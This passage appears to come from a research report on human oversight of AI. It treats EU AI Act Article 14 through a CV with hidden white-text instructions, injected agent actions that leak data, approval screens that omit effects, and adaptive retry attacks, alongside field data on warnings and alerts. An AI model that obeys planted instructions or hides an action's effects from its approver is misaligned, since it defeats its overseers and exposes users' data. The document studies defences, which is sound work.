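Tools for interpreting the score might also help. Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into 488 questions for providers. One question is which tools, such as feature importance or counterfactuals, enable overseers to interpret outputs properly. A counterfactual shows how the result would change if the input were different. Here the software could remove one passage of the CV at a time and score it again, and the score would drop sharply when the hidden sentence was removed. This works even with a closed model, because it needs only the model's answers. A written justification from the same model would be much less useful, because the model might cite the candidate's experience and leave out the instruction.

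The other abilities in paragraph 4 help little until somebody finds the hidden sentence. A training course or an on-screen warning about automation bias would probably satisfy the paragraph's wording, and it might lead the recruiter to open more of the files, but it would not make the white text visible. The recruiter can remove a name from the list or halt the system at any time, but has no reason to do either. Once somebody finds the sentence, the employer can stop the system, strip out hidden text and rank all 400 applicants again, although it may already have sent the rejection letters.

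The recorded approval proves that a particular person approved a particular list at a particular time. It is some evidence that the employer assigned oversight to somebody, as Article 26 requires, but it does not show that this person had the training or time to do it. It is little evidence of compliance with Article 14, which depends on what the system enabled the recruiter to notice. On the facts above, the recruiter could reject the candidate but, with no view of the extracted text and no warning, had no way of knowing there was a reason to. The provider would have a weak case that oversight was effective.

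A recruiter's failure to catch one manipulated CV does not prove a breach either. The Article aims to "prevent or minimise" risks, so a provider who supplied a good comparison tool could still comply even if an applicant got past it. Better evidence of oversight than a signature would include what the screen showed, how long the recruiter spent on it, how often recruiters change the ranking, and how many planted test CVs they catch. The logs required by the Act may contain some of this. If they also include the extracted text, the employer could check whether earlier applicants had used the same trick.

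Responsibility depends on what the provider built and what it told the employer. If the software passed invisible text to the model and the instructions never mentioned the danger, the fault lies mostly with the provider. If the instructions told recruiters to check the extracted text before approving a shortlist and the employer skipped that step to save time, the employer has breached its duty to follow the instructions. A provider cannot shift responsibility merely by writing "check for manipulation" in the manual, because the system must still enable people to check.

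The employer must also ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. It didn't write the CV, but it chose to accept formatted documents, and a plain web form would have made it harder to hide instructions in white text. Whether that choice amounts to control is arguable. Even if it does, the duty concerns relevance and representativeness, and planted instructions are a different problem.

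The company that makes the language model is less directly involved in the dispute. Punzi and colleagues explain that the vendor of the finished recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, even though the model's maker only has to give the vendor fairly general documentation. The Act requires the two companies to set out the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement, but the EU's AI Office has yet to publish the voluntary template terms meant to help them draft one. A vendor might still not know how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document, but it could find out by testing the model with such documents, so the lack of information is only a partial excuse.

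Neither Article places these duties on the recruiter personally. But the recruiter's name is on the approval, so an employer looking for someone to blame may blame the recruiter first. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### The debate over nominal oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green, makes the best-known case against rules like Article 14. Green argues that such rules assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that they often can't, and that the rules therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool because somebody will check its output, and when the check fails, the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability. Green would require institutions to justify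 using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

The recruitment case fits the argument well. Because a recruiter signs off the result, the employer may be comfortable letting a model rank 400 people even though strangers can manipulate it. Without the recruiter, the employer might have asked the vendor harder questions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the criticism to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision point. They add that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight needs, so a recruiter who has relied on rankings for two years may be a worse judge of CVs than when she started. Unlike Green, they mainly want to improve the overseer's position.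 They ask developers to build interfaces that help people understand again what the agent is doing, and deployers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the lawyers Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. Providers must enable awareness of the bias, but it may stem largely from how the deployer organises the work, including the time pressure and the number of cases. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly, and they want the harmonised standards to draw on current research into how people work with AI. The draft standard's clause on testing could be a step in that direction.

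In reply, several writers point to the word "effectively". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, which mere presence does not satisfy. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) goes further and separates oversight from approval altogether. An overseer, on its account, can intervene without taking part in every decision, and somebody who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if nothing can happen without their click. A person who monitors a system well may thus protect people better than one who approves everything it does. (The two-person rule for biometric matches fits this account badly, since it makes human confirmation a necessary step.)

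The paper contrasts the Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means and seems at first sight to require a person in each decision. The problem of nominal oversight therefore extends beyond the AI Act's high-risk list. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers human oversight of automated decision-making in general and places it in a history that runs from mechanised production lines to systems that decide with minimal human involvement.

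The reply is convincing as a reading of the text. If oversight has to be effective, a provider has not complied when it sells a ranking system that doesn't let recruiters see the model's input, no matter who signed the list. But the reply answers Green only if somebody checks that oversight is effective. For recruitment systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address effective oversight. A provider can show an inspector the stop button much more easily than it can show that recruiters notice when to press it.

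Even that assessment is not compulsory until December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until then contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. An employer buying a ranking system now could, for instance, make payment depend on whether the vendor's screen helps recruiters find a set number of planted CVs in a trial.

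## What an approver can and cannot catch in principle

Article 14 and the security guidance both depend on the approver being able to tell a bad proposal from a good one. Sometimes this is impossible, however carefully the approver looks. Even when it is possible, approval achieves less because attacks are rare and attackers can retry. These limits follow from logic and simple arithmetic, but only experiments can show how well people actually do.

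### Four conditions

Approval stops an injected action when four conditions hold:

1. The action reaches the approval step.
2. The screen shows true evidence, and enough of it to reveal that the user did not authorise the action.
3. The approver knows what the user authorised and attends to the evidence.
4. The action that runs is the one the approver decided on.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break down human oversight similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, asking whether the right information is available, whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, and whether the overseer has the authority and practical means to intervene. When the overseer is approving software actions, the action that runs must also be the one that was approved. This requirement hardly arises in one of their examples, in which a radiologist corrects an AI tool's report.

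The invoice email can skip approval, for instance if a standing rule allows mail to the auditor. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval of individual operations, but they warn that "always allow" buttons silently increase the number of operations that run without a prompt. The agent might also leak the rows by putting them in the address of a web page it requests, and an application may class that request as harmless reading.

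If the email does reach the approver, the screen may mislead them. The agent could describe a file of raw rows as "summary totals for the auditor". Accurate descriptions can also omit important effects. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that asked to install a project's software packages. The approval record gave the exact command, but did not mention that the installation also ran a follow-up script and wrote a file. Of 111 approvals that they matched with what then ran, 40 omitted at least one kind of effect. In 23 of those, an expert could have inferred the missing effects from general knowledge of what such commands do. The cases covered nine chosen mechanisms, so the proportion in everyday use may differ.

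Good evidence doesn't help an approver who doesn't know what to compare it with. For example, a screen that listed every row of report.csv would alarm only someone who knew of the restriction to summary totals. Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable here because some of what a user wants never appears in the prompt, so no model can infer it. That is a reason to ask the user in particular, but it holds only while the user is paying attention, and fatigue, habituation and automation bias all reduce that attention.

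The application also has to carry out the approver's decision. The contents of report.csv could change after approval, or an agent denied permission to email the file might upload it with another tool. *Approval Laundering* (2026), which classifies such mismatches in coding agents, also includes approvals that carry over to a later session or to a subordinate agent.

Each condition matters only if the ones before it hold, so the rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of injected actions reach the approval step, that the screen shows enough evidence to recognise half of those, that the approver refuses 90 per cent of the recognisable ones, and that the application always honours the decision. Approval then stops 36 per cent of injected actions, not counting any refused by chance. Perfect vigilance would raise that to only 40 per cent, whereas sufficient evidence on every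 screen would raise it to 72 per cent.

### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues divide forbidden actions by what it takes to recognise them. A local violation is evident from the proposed action and its arguments, such as emailing the invoices to a stranger's address. A cumulative violation looks permitted, and the approver can recognise it only by relating it to earlier steps or to where the data came from. For example, sending report.csv to the auditor is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from.

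In one run of the invoice task, the agent puts summary totals in report.csv. In another, it follows the instruction injected through the vendor's note and copies in the raw rows. Both times, the approver sees the same request to send report.csv to the auditor, but should approve the first and refuse the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two cases have identical approval records but require different decisions, no rule that uses only the record can guarantee the right decision in both, even if it decides partly at random.

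The proof also applies to a person who sees only the screen. The approver is equally likely to refuse the request in both runs, so the catch rate equals the false refusal rate. Looking at the screen more closely does not change either rate. An approver who refuses 3 per cent of such requests stops 3 per cent of the attacks, and one who refuses half of them stops half of the attacks but also half of the legitimate emails.

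A suspicious approver can open report.csv and see the raw rows. But some violations arise from several actions together, and inspecting only one of them won't reveal the problem. Suppose the user has also told the agent to keep each supplier's figures private. The agent emails the total for all suppliers and, a day later, the total for all but one. The recipient can subtract to get the omitted supplier's figure, though neither email contains it. An approver who sees only the later email has no reason to refuse it. The application can supply the missing history, and Hossain and colleagues built a screen that does this, but the history has to come from a record that the attacker's text cannot alter.

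An average catch rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a test uses equal numbers of local and cumulative violations, and the approver catches 97 per cent of the local ones but only 3 per cent of the cumulative ones. The average catch rate is 50 per cent, but an attacker who knows about the weakness would use only cumulative violations, and 97 per cent of them would get through.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for refusing

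Many prompts fall between these extremes, showing some evidence but nothing conclusive. Psychologists analyse such judgments with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their tendency to favour one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people checking AI outputs for errors and unfairness.

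On this theory, every proposal arouses some degree of suspicion. Injected actions arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap: a legitimate payment to a new supplier can look odd, and a well-made injection can look routine. The approver refuses whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion, the decision threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The formula that Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives becomes, in the terms used here:

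d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is about −1.88. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups, but real data often depart from this somewhat.

Wixted compares two people judging whether they have seen faces before. Person A says yes to 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones. Person B says yes to 98 per cent of the old faces and 50 per cent of the new ones. A is right 84 per cent of the time and B only 74 per cent, but both distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well (d′ of about 2). B is more willing to say yes, and would have looked like the better judge if the test had contained only old faces. A trial that sends approvers only injected actions has the same flaw, because an approver can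 score well by being suspicious of everything.

An organisation can therefore raise its catch rate in two ways. It can raise sensitivity through better evidence, clearer knowledge of the user's instructions and closer attention, or it can lower the threshold for refusal, so that staff refuse more actions, harmful or not. A memo telling staff to be careful may only lower the threshold, and it could do nothing else for the two identical report.csv screens, where sensitivity is zero.

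### When attacks are rare

In an illustrative case, a person who works with an agent all day answers 200 approval prompts a day, and an attacker's text causes 1 in 10,000 of them, or one every 50 days. The approver refuses 50 per cent of injected actions, close to the 45 per cent that Hossain and colleagues measured with a conventional prompt, and 3 per cent of legitimate ones. Over 50 days, the approver wrongly refuses about 300 legitimate actions and has an even chance of refusing the injected one, so about 1 refusal in 600 stops an attack.

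An approver who makes six needless refusals a day and waits 100 days on average for one that matters would naturally start to refuse less often. The assumed rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.88, and the table shows what happens if the approver keeps that sensitivity and changes only the threshold.

| False refusal rate | Catch rate | False refusals per day | Share of refusals that stop an attack |
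|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 90% | 55 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3% | 50% | 6 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.3% | 19% | 0.6 | 1 in 160 |

The most lenient approver in the table distinguishes good actions from bad ones as well as the others do, so a low catch rate does not by itself prove fatigue. Leniency can also be reasonable. Lowering the false refusal rate from 3 to 0.3 per cent avoids roughly 880 false refusals for each extra attack it lets through. If each false refusal wastes two minutes, that saves about 29 hours. Leniency makes sense if a successful attack would only misplace a calendar entry, but not if it could expose a customer database.

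*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes a similar calculation for computer intrusion alarms. It assumes a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are. An approver who catches 50 per cent of attacks would have to refuse only about 1 in 20,000 legitimate actions for half of all refusals to stop an attack. That requires a sensitivity of about 3.9, twice the value assumed here.

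The rarity of attacks also makes bad approvers hard to spot. Someone who approves everything is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. An approver who catches half of the attacks lets through 1 injected action in about 19,400 approvals, and a few weeks of records would not be enough to tell the two approvers apart. Laboratory studies of people searching for rare targets suggest that approvers may also catch a smaller share of attacks when attacks are rare.

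### When the attacker can try again

An attacker who fails once can often send another request. If the approver catches a share *c* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − *c*ⁿ. Over ten attempts, that chance is 65 per cent if the approver catches 90 per cent of them on average, and 99.9 per cent if the approver catches half.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates an agent under an attacker's full control that keeps sending requests to a reviewer who initially catches 90 per cent of the bad ones. With no rules restricting the agent, every run ended in a severe action, such as an unauthorised configuration change. When the researchers removed fatigue and the wearing effect of repeated requests, 93 per cent of runs still ended that way. The reviewer is a formula, so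 these results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of people.

Real attempts are seldom independent. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), researchers attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks, making up to 64 attempts at each task and revising the attacks along the way. Success rates rose from between 0.5 and 4 per cent with the original text to between 31 and 95 per cent. Repetition alone cannot explain the rise for Kimi K2. At its original rate of 0.59 per cent, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on at most 32 per cent of tasks, but the revised attacks succeeded on 95 per cent. The same calculation gives a maximum of 73 per cent for Sonnet 5, but the attacks succeeded on only 31 per cent, probably because no version worked on some tasks. In its initial experiments on getting a model to break its safety rules, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found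 that ten attempts with revisions based on earlier failures did no better than ten independent repeats of the first attempt.

Those attacks targeted models, and the formula could overestimate or underestimate the risk with a human approver. Someone who has noticed that the raw rows must not leave will probably notice it again, so ten near-identical requests may be little more dangerous than one, but an approver who cannot see the problem will approve the first request.

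An attacker is less likely to succeed if a refusal does more than block a single action. If it ends the session, the attacker gets only one try, and a 90 per cent catch rate leaves a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 65 per cent. If it also raises an alarm, somebody can find the vendor's note and remove it before another session opens it. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a related rule, which automatically denies further requests after a fixed number in one session. The share of runs that ended in a severe action was 17 per cent with a limit of one request, 37 per cent with a limit of two and 98 per cent with a limit of eight. The limit of one also reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks by about four percentage points.

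Such rules interrupt more work and raise more false alarms the more often approvers refuse legitimate actions. In the example of 200 prompts a day, ending the session at every refusal would interrupt legitimate work six times a day, and investigators would check about 600 alarms for each real attack. An approver who knows this may hesitate to refuse, and so catch fewer attacks. An application could offer separate buttons for "not now" and "I didn't ask for this", and end the session only when the approver chooses the second.

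### Adding other layers

Engineers call the use of several imperfect safeguards defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If an automatic reviewer misses 10 per cent of injected actions and the approver misses 50 per cent, together they miss 5 per cent, provided their failures are independent. If the approver also misses everything the reviewer misses, together they still miss 10 per cent, the same as the reviewer alone.

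The automatic reviewer and the approver are likely to miss some of the same problems. Neither can recognise a cumulative violation without the history of earlier actions. Wang and colleagues point out that planted text that fools the agent may also fool a model set to judge it, and it may fool the person too. The reviewer also removes the obvious attacks, so the approver faces harder ones than in a test that used the full range. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of injected actions, the approver in the earlier example sees one every 500 days instead of every 50.

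Safeguards that different people build separately can still fail on the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern among AI judges of agent actions. Two judges each missed 10.5 per cent of 560 actions that they should have blocked. They missed the same action in 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The errors of one judge and a layer of fixed text-matching rules were much closer to independent, with 1.3 per cent of actions missed by both, compared with an expected 1.4 per cent.

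Yang's tests included no human reviewer and no attacker who adapts. The judges sometimes answered "review", which passes the case to a person, but the study had no data on what that person would have done. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether those answers counted as catches or misses.

Adding layers cannot remove a blind spot that all of them share. *SAGE* (2026) shows mathematically that adding layers cannot guarantee a combined miss rate below the probability of a common cause that defeats them all. For example, if 5 per cent of injected actions are cumulative violations and no layer can see the action history, another layer that lacks the history will miss that 5 per cent too.

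The approver is most useful for actions that the other safeguards cannot judge. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a strict rule-based monitor already blocked every severe action, so adding human approval for severe actions made no difference. Also requiring approval for less severe actions whenever the agent had read outside text cut successful attacks from 23 to 9 per cent of runs. The attacks that had passed the monitor used permitted actions to produce wrong content, such as a false figure in a report the agent was allowed to write. An approver can catch such an error only if they know the correct figure.

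## Field measurements of warnings, consent dialogs and alerts

The calculations so far have mostly used assumed catch rates. But people have answered security and safety prompts for decades, and browser makers, websites and hospitals have recorded millions of their responses. How often people heed a prompt varies enormously with the kind of prompt. In 2013, Firefox users turned back at more than 90% of malware warnings, while clinicians in one New York network accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

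### Browser warnings

A malware or phishing warning fills the browser window when an address is on Google's list of sites that infect computers or steal passwords. The list is very rarely wrong, so nearly everyone who continues to the site is making a mistake. An SSL warning, named after an older term for the encryption behind "https" addresses, appears when the browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the genuine site. An eavesdropper can cause this, but harmless causes such as a badly configured server or a wifi log-in page are probably much more common.

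Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted the responses to 25.4 million such warnings between late April and early July 2013. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people overrode to reach the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
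| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware warnings are almost always right, so the top row comes close to measuring a catch rate, which was about 93 per cent in Firefox and 77 per cent in Chrome. This was better than security researchers had expected. Earlier laboratory studies had found that 55 to 80 per cent of people clicked through a similar Firefox SSL warning. But in one of those studies, 46 per cent of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

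The SSL figures are harder to compare. Firefox's rate comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions, while Chrome's comes from millions. Chrome also did not let users override SSL warnings on some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, where people might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this restriction could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

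Some of the same data point to fatigue. Chrome users overrode the most common SSL error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, 82 per cent of the time, and about half of those who did so took less than 1.7 seconds. They overrode expired certificates 57 per cent of the time and took longer to do it. Users may have grown tired of the common error, but they may also have found an expired certificate more surprising because the site used to work. Under either explanation, the difference shows that at least some users took in what the warning said.

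Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 per cent of SSL warnings. If an approval screen put the origin of a file such as report.csv behind a "details" link, users would probably click it almost as rarely.

Expertise didn't reliably make people heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that users of Linux and of pre-release browsers, whom they consider more technically skilled, overrode several kinds of warning more often than other users did. Many users of coding agents are similarly skilled and may be similarly confident.

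### Changing the design

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment in which some Chrome users saw a copy of Firefox's warning. The click-through rate fell from 67.9 to 56.1 per cent. After allowing for an extra confirmation box in the real Firefox, the researchers attribute between a third and a half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers to the warning's design. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user made almost no difference. An extra click also made almost no difference, since 98 per cent of people who pressed the first button to continue also pressed the second.

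Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's SSL warning (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They replaced the technical language with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, made the button for leaving bright blue, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In a randomised trial, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 30.9 to 58.3 per cent. With the new words in the old layout, it was only 32.1 per cent, so almost all of the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the design to everyone, the share rose from 37 to 62 per cent. It was still 61 per cent several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the increase.

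Understanding improved much less. The researchers asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. With the old wording, 38 per cent correctly chose the hacker, compared with 49 per cent with the new wording, which is about what random guessing would produce.

In signal detection terms, the redesign probably lowered the threshold for refusal without making people much better at telling real attacks from false alarms. Nobody can check this directly, because the browser could not identify which warnings were due to attacks. A lower threshold is a reasonable goal for SSL warnings, where the user loses only one web page by refusing needlessly, but on an agent's approval screen a needless refusal blocks work the user had asked for.

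### Remembering an earlier answer

Browser designers also have to decide how long to store a user's decision to override a warning, which is much the same problem as how long a standing rule should last. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, tested six policies on 1.6 million SSL warnings in Chrome. People heeded 56 per cent of warnings when Chrome stored the decision only until the end of the browsing session, and 75 per cent when it stored the decision for three months.

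Part of that increase may only reflect how many warnings users see. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite its warning. If the browser shows the warning every time, the user overrides nine warnings out of ten. If it saves the user's first decision, the user overrides one out of two, though their behaviour hasn't changed. Removing repeated prompts from an agent could raise its users' refusal rate in the same way without making them more attentive.

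Remembering exceptions for longer also preserved mistakes. Weinberger and Felt counted it as regret when someone who had overridden a warning heeded it the next time it appeared. The regret rate was 16 per cent with the session policy and 26 per cent with the three-month policy. The measure is crude, since a person may turn back the second time only because something distracted them. Chrome settled on one week, which gave 70 per cent adherence and 21 per cent regret in the experiment. It also forgets the exception early if the site presents a valid certificate. Designers of standing rules could similarly cancel a permission when circumstances change.

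### Trust in the familiar

People pay less attention to warnings about things they trust. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analysed 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users overrode 25.4 per cent of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1 per cent of warnings about new ones. In a survey, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They seemed not to realise that attackers sometimes take over reputable sites temporarily.

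People may develop the same misplaced trust in an agent that has reconciled invoices correctly for months. But familiarity is only part of the explanation. The daily override rate for previously visited sites varied between 16 and 54 per cent within four weeks, and the researchers could not establish why.

Surveys taken at the moment of decision also suggest a mixture of causes. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) report why more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users heeded or ignored real warnings, according to the users themselves. They gave many reasons, which depended on the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. People may not be aware of their own habits, so the answers could understate habituation, but they still give reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone would fix everything.

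### Consent dialogs and app permissions

Like agent approvals, consent dialogs ask permission for something and don't warn of a specific danger. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to agree, although the researchers had expected polite wording to encourage consent, as it does in social psychology experiments. They conclude that users had become so accustomed to compulsory licence agreements that they accepted blindly when a dialog looked like one. They inferred this explanation from clicks, but the experiment was randomised, so the wording did cause the difference in consent.

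If the inference is right, people will tend to respond by reflex to an approval box that looks like every other "OK to continue?" box. A less familiar screen might interrupt that reflex, at least until people get used to it.

Cookie banners have since given researchers even more prompts to study. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) randomised the notices shown to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, varying their position, the number of choices, and which option was highlighted or selected in advance. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) also randomised banners and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. Putting options behind extra clicks had a strong effect.

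This seems to contradict the browser experiments, in which the extra click hardly mattered. The likely reason is that people want different things in the two situations. Someone overriding a browser warning has decided to reach the page and will click again to get there, while someone facing a cookie banner mostly wants it to go away and takes the shortest route. An approver waiting for an agent to finish is probably more like the person facing the cookie banner, so an application that lets people approve with one click but requires an explanation for every refusal is likely to get few refusals.

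Many people may not mind cookies, so accepting them isn't necessarily an error. App permissions show more clearly whether people pay attention. Older versions of Android listed everything an app could do, such as sending text messages that cost money, and the user had to accept the whole list to install the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied this screen with an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. In the laboratory, 17 per cent looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42 per cent did not know that permissions existed, according to a presentation by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers. Fewer still understood what the permissions meant.

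The laboratory study had only 25 participants, so these percentages are rough, but a similar share of survey respondents, 17.5 per cent, said that they looked. The design also gave people little reason to read, because they could not refuse one permission and keep the app. Plan approval has the same weakness if the user can only accept or reject the whole plan.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors' working conditions are probably the closest to those of someone who approves an agent's actions all day. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination. The doctor can override the alert, which is like approving an agent's action, or change the prescription, which is like refusing one.

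Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46 to 96 per cent. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95 per cent of them. The software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for inpatients.

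Many of these overrides were correct, so the high rates do not prove that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians and pharmacists checked samples of overrides against medical records and guidelines, and judged between 29 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. The patient might have taken the drug before without trouble, or the doctor might already have planned to monitor the risk. The share judged appropriate was 63 to 100 per cent for allergy alerts and 0 to 95 per cent for drug-interaction alerts.

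*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that only 7.3 per cent of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all of them would have been right more than nine times out of ten. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, which makes the figure lower than it would be for all alerts.

The override rate is a poor guide to the catch rate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 alerts. Their catch rate was then at most 68 per cent (40 of 59), which assumes that all 40 alerts they accepted deserved action.

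*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78 per cent of alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers found only 29 per cent of the sampled overrides appropriate. The same calculation gives a catch rate of at most 28 per cent. The two studies' override rates differ by 18 points, and their maximum catch rates differ by about 40. Both maximums are rough, particularly the Harvard one, because that sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often.

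Inappropriate overrides can do harm. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at injuries from drugs, and all five linked such overrides to more injuries.

### Whether repetition wears doctors down

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to find out what drives overrides. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The study compared two explanations. One is cognitive overload, in which people miss the useful alerts because too many useless ones surround them. The other is desensitisation, which is essentially habituation.

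The evidence favoured overload. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30 per cent with each additional reminder per patient visit. It dropped by a further 10 per cent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The study compared clinicians and was not an experiment, so sicker patients could explain some of the effect, although the researchers adjusted for that.

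The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. Responses declined after an early peak for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder concerned flu vaccination, and responses probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already had their injections. However, six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands of prompts a year may have been desensitised before the new ones were introduced. An earlier study that the researchers cite did find that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial declined steadily over 36 weeks.

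Repeating an alert rarely changed a clinician's response. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time also overrode 88 per cent of its repeats, and 99.9 per cent for drug alerts. They may have been inattentive, or they may have sensibly dismissed a question they had already answered. Either way, the repeats took up time and achieved little. An AI agent that asks the same question about the same file again is unlikely to get a fresh judgment.

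Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that timing also matters. They described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

### Sign-in requests

Sign-in requests differ from the cases above because an attacker may be using them to wear the user down. Many companies protect accounts with an app that asks the owner to approve each sign-in on their phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can try to sign in repeatedly, sending the owner a new request each time. The attacker needs the owner to accept only once, perhaps by reflex or to stop the phone buzzing. This is a simpler form of the attack on overloaded reviewers that OWASP warns of.

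Number matching, a common defence, requires the account owner to type a number shown on the sign-in page into the phone app. Owners who did not start the sign-in cannot see the number, so preventing a careless approval does not depend on their vigilance. An attacker who started the sign-in can see the number but has to get it to the owner, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department.

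Number matching would not transfer directly to agents. It establishes that the person started the session, which is also true in a prompt injection. A user who asked for the invoices to be reconciled could copy the number from the screen and approve the theft. A useful equivalent would ask for something that differs between the authorised action and the injected one. Having the user type the recipient's address from memory would reveal that a message was going to a stranger, but not that raw rows were going to the auditor.

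### From warnings to agent approvals

The high success rates of browser warnings are a poor guide to how well approval prompts will work, because the browser has already detected the danger. The warning identifies the site as dangerous and shows which button is safe, so users only have to believe it. An ordinary approval prompt is neutral because the application has not determined whether the action is injected, and the approver has to work that out. The malware figures are more relevant to a system in which an automatic reviewer flags a few suspicious actions for a person to decide. If those flags were as reliable as Google's list, people might well heed most of them.

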